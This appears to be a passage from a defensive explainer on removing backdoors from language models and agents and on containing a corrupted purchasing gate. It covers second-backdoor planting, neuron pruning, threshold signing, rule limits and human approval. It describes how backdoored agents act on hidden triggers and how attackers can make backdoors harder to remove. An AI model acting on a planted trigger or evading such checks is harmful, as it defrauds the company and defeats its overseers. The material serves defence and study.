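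Planting the second backdoor was often enough to neutralise the original. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 runs. It erased the original in 56 of those, left it intact in 15 and left part of it in 10. In the other 19, the agent still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action. Sometimes it carried out the defender's planted action instead, so that action should be harmless.

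After the last step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. These were 21 of the 22 runs in which the team trained the agent simply to carry on with its task, and 14 of the 18 in which the agent had to announce the trigger and refuse. However, relatively few of the 40 runs involved backdoors that had survived the second step intact, so the method may work less well on those that are hardest to remove.

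Attackers can make removal harder by using several backdoors. When the model had two to four original backdoors, planting another erased each of them only about 36% of the time, although the last step still removed 19 of the 21 that the team followed up. A backdoor's durability also depends on the attacker's training examples. When the team took five backdoors that had been hard to remove and replanted them with examples written by a different model, four disappeared at the second step. An attacker could therefore try several sources of examples and keep whichever gives the most durable backdoor.

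Other groups have found the same spillover. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) removed several backdoors from a model by training against only one of them. It suggests planting known backdoors during a model's original training and removing them later, as a kind of vaccination. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender's trigger could be a word, a biblical style or a sentence structure. The paper reports that ordinary performance was about the same or better afterwards, though some of its scores fell by almost a tenth.

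With all of these methods, the defender can't confirm that the original backdoor has gone, because testing for it requires the trigger.

### Pruning the neurons involved

A backdoor is easier to remove when the defender knows its trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes the defender does, and edits the model's weights. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. It first recovers the trigger from the model, then trains the model on 512 clean prompts to answer as if the trigger weren't there.

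*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method that needs only a rough substitute for the backdoor's trigger. The method searches for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. These are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the planted triggers, but they work about as well. The method then compares each neuron's activity with and without these strings and sharply reduces the weights of the roughly one in a thousand neurons that respond most. This disabled the planted triggers too.

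| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with the recovered trigger | The trigger | 95% | 1% | Score of 3.57 before, 3.56 after |
| Neuron pruning | Strings that cause the misbehaviour | 65% | Under 3% | About 97% kept |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | Nothing about the original | About 100% | Under 5% in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 points lower when the agent was trained to get on with its task |

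After pruning, the planted triggers still worked about 10% of the time on one of the five models and less than 2% of the time on the others. Results varied much more with ordinary safety fine-tuning, which the study used for comparison. It cut the success rate to about 1% on one model but left it at 54% on another.

The pruning study used fixed words and phrases that made a model comply with harmful requests, and Huang and colleagues studied agents that take actions. Neither study tested a gate triggered by a topic. To prune the purchasing gate, the company would have to search for strings that make it approve orders it should block. Nobody has shown that those strings affect the same neurons that respond to an office move.

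### Limiting what one corrupted part can do

Any of these defences can fail without the company knowing. The company should therefore also design the system so that one corrupted part can't do much damage on its own.

*Threshold signing* splits the secret key between several machines. In the earlier RSA example, the key had *N* = 3233 and the order's hash was 2790. The secret exponent can be 413, which the company could split into 100 for one machine and 313 for another. The first returns 2790¹⁰⁰ mod 3233 = 2270 and the second returns 2790³¹³ mod 3233 = 3055. Multiplying the two gives

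2270 · 3055 mod 3233 = 65,

which is the ordinary signature, so the bank's verifier doesn't have to change. Practical schemes can let any two of three machines sign, so that one broken machine doesn't halt purchases.

In threshold signing with a full-sized key, a corrupted machine can't sign alone and can leak only its own share, which is useless by itself. But a corrupted library that runs on all the machines can leak all the shares, so the machines should run different software. They should also generate the key jointly, because a machine that creates the whole key and then splits it could leak it first. For ECDSA, they have to generate each nonce jointly too, since a known nonce reveals the key. Threshold signing doesn't protect against a poisoned gate if every machine signs whatever the gate approves.

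A rule-based gate after the learned one limits what an attacker can gain by poisoning the learned gate, as long as the rules count totals across all of the company's agents. Ten agents with separate limits of $1,000 a month can together lose $10,000 a month. For tool calls, a rule might let an agent read any file in a project but delete only files it created. The rule-based gate can't stop fraud within the limits or a corrupted signer that signs orders no gate has approved. If the bank enforces the same limits from its own copy of the rules, an attacker has to corrupt the bank's checks as well to exceed them.

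Reducing each request to a fixed format before it reaches the learned gate removes most places where a trigger could hide, including the room needed for a hidden signature. Suppose the gate receives only one of 5,000 catalogue items, one of 30 purposes and a whole number of dollars up to 200. That allows 30 million possible requests, which the company could test in a little over eight hours at 1,000 a second. It could then look for odd patterns among the approvals, such as a purpose for which the gate approves everything.

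A combination of permitted values, such as a certain item with a certain purpose, can still be a trigger. Also, if a model converts the original request into the fixed format, a backdoor in that model could record a gift card as a monitor. A rule can catch this substitution by comparing the catalogue number with the one in the shop's signed order. The purpose can't be checked this way, because only the employee knows what the purchase is for.

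Human approval can stop a large payment even if the agent and the learned gate are both corrupted. It works only if the person sees the actual payee, item and amount, displayed by ordinary code, because a corrupted model could write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent order. The approver's device should also sign the exact order on the screen, and the bank should check that signature, so that nobody can substitute a different order afterwards. Approval doesn't protect against a series of small frauds that are each below the approval threshold. If the threshold is too low, people will get so many requests that they start approving them without reading.

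The screen can also be corrupted. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the web software its staff used to approve transfers. Several people had to approve the transfer, and they did so because their screens showed a routine transaction. Requiring more approvers wouldn't have helped if they had all relied on the same web software. A separate device that decoded and displayed the transaction before signing it could have revealed the difference.
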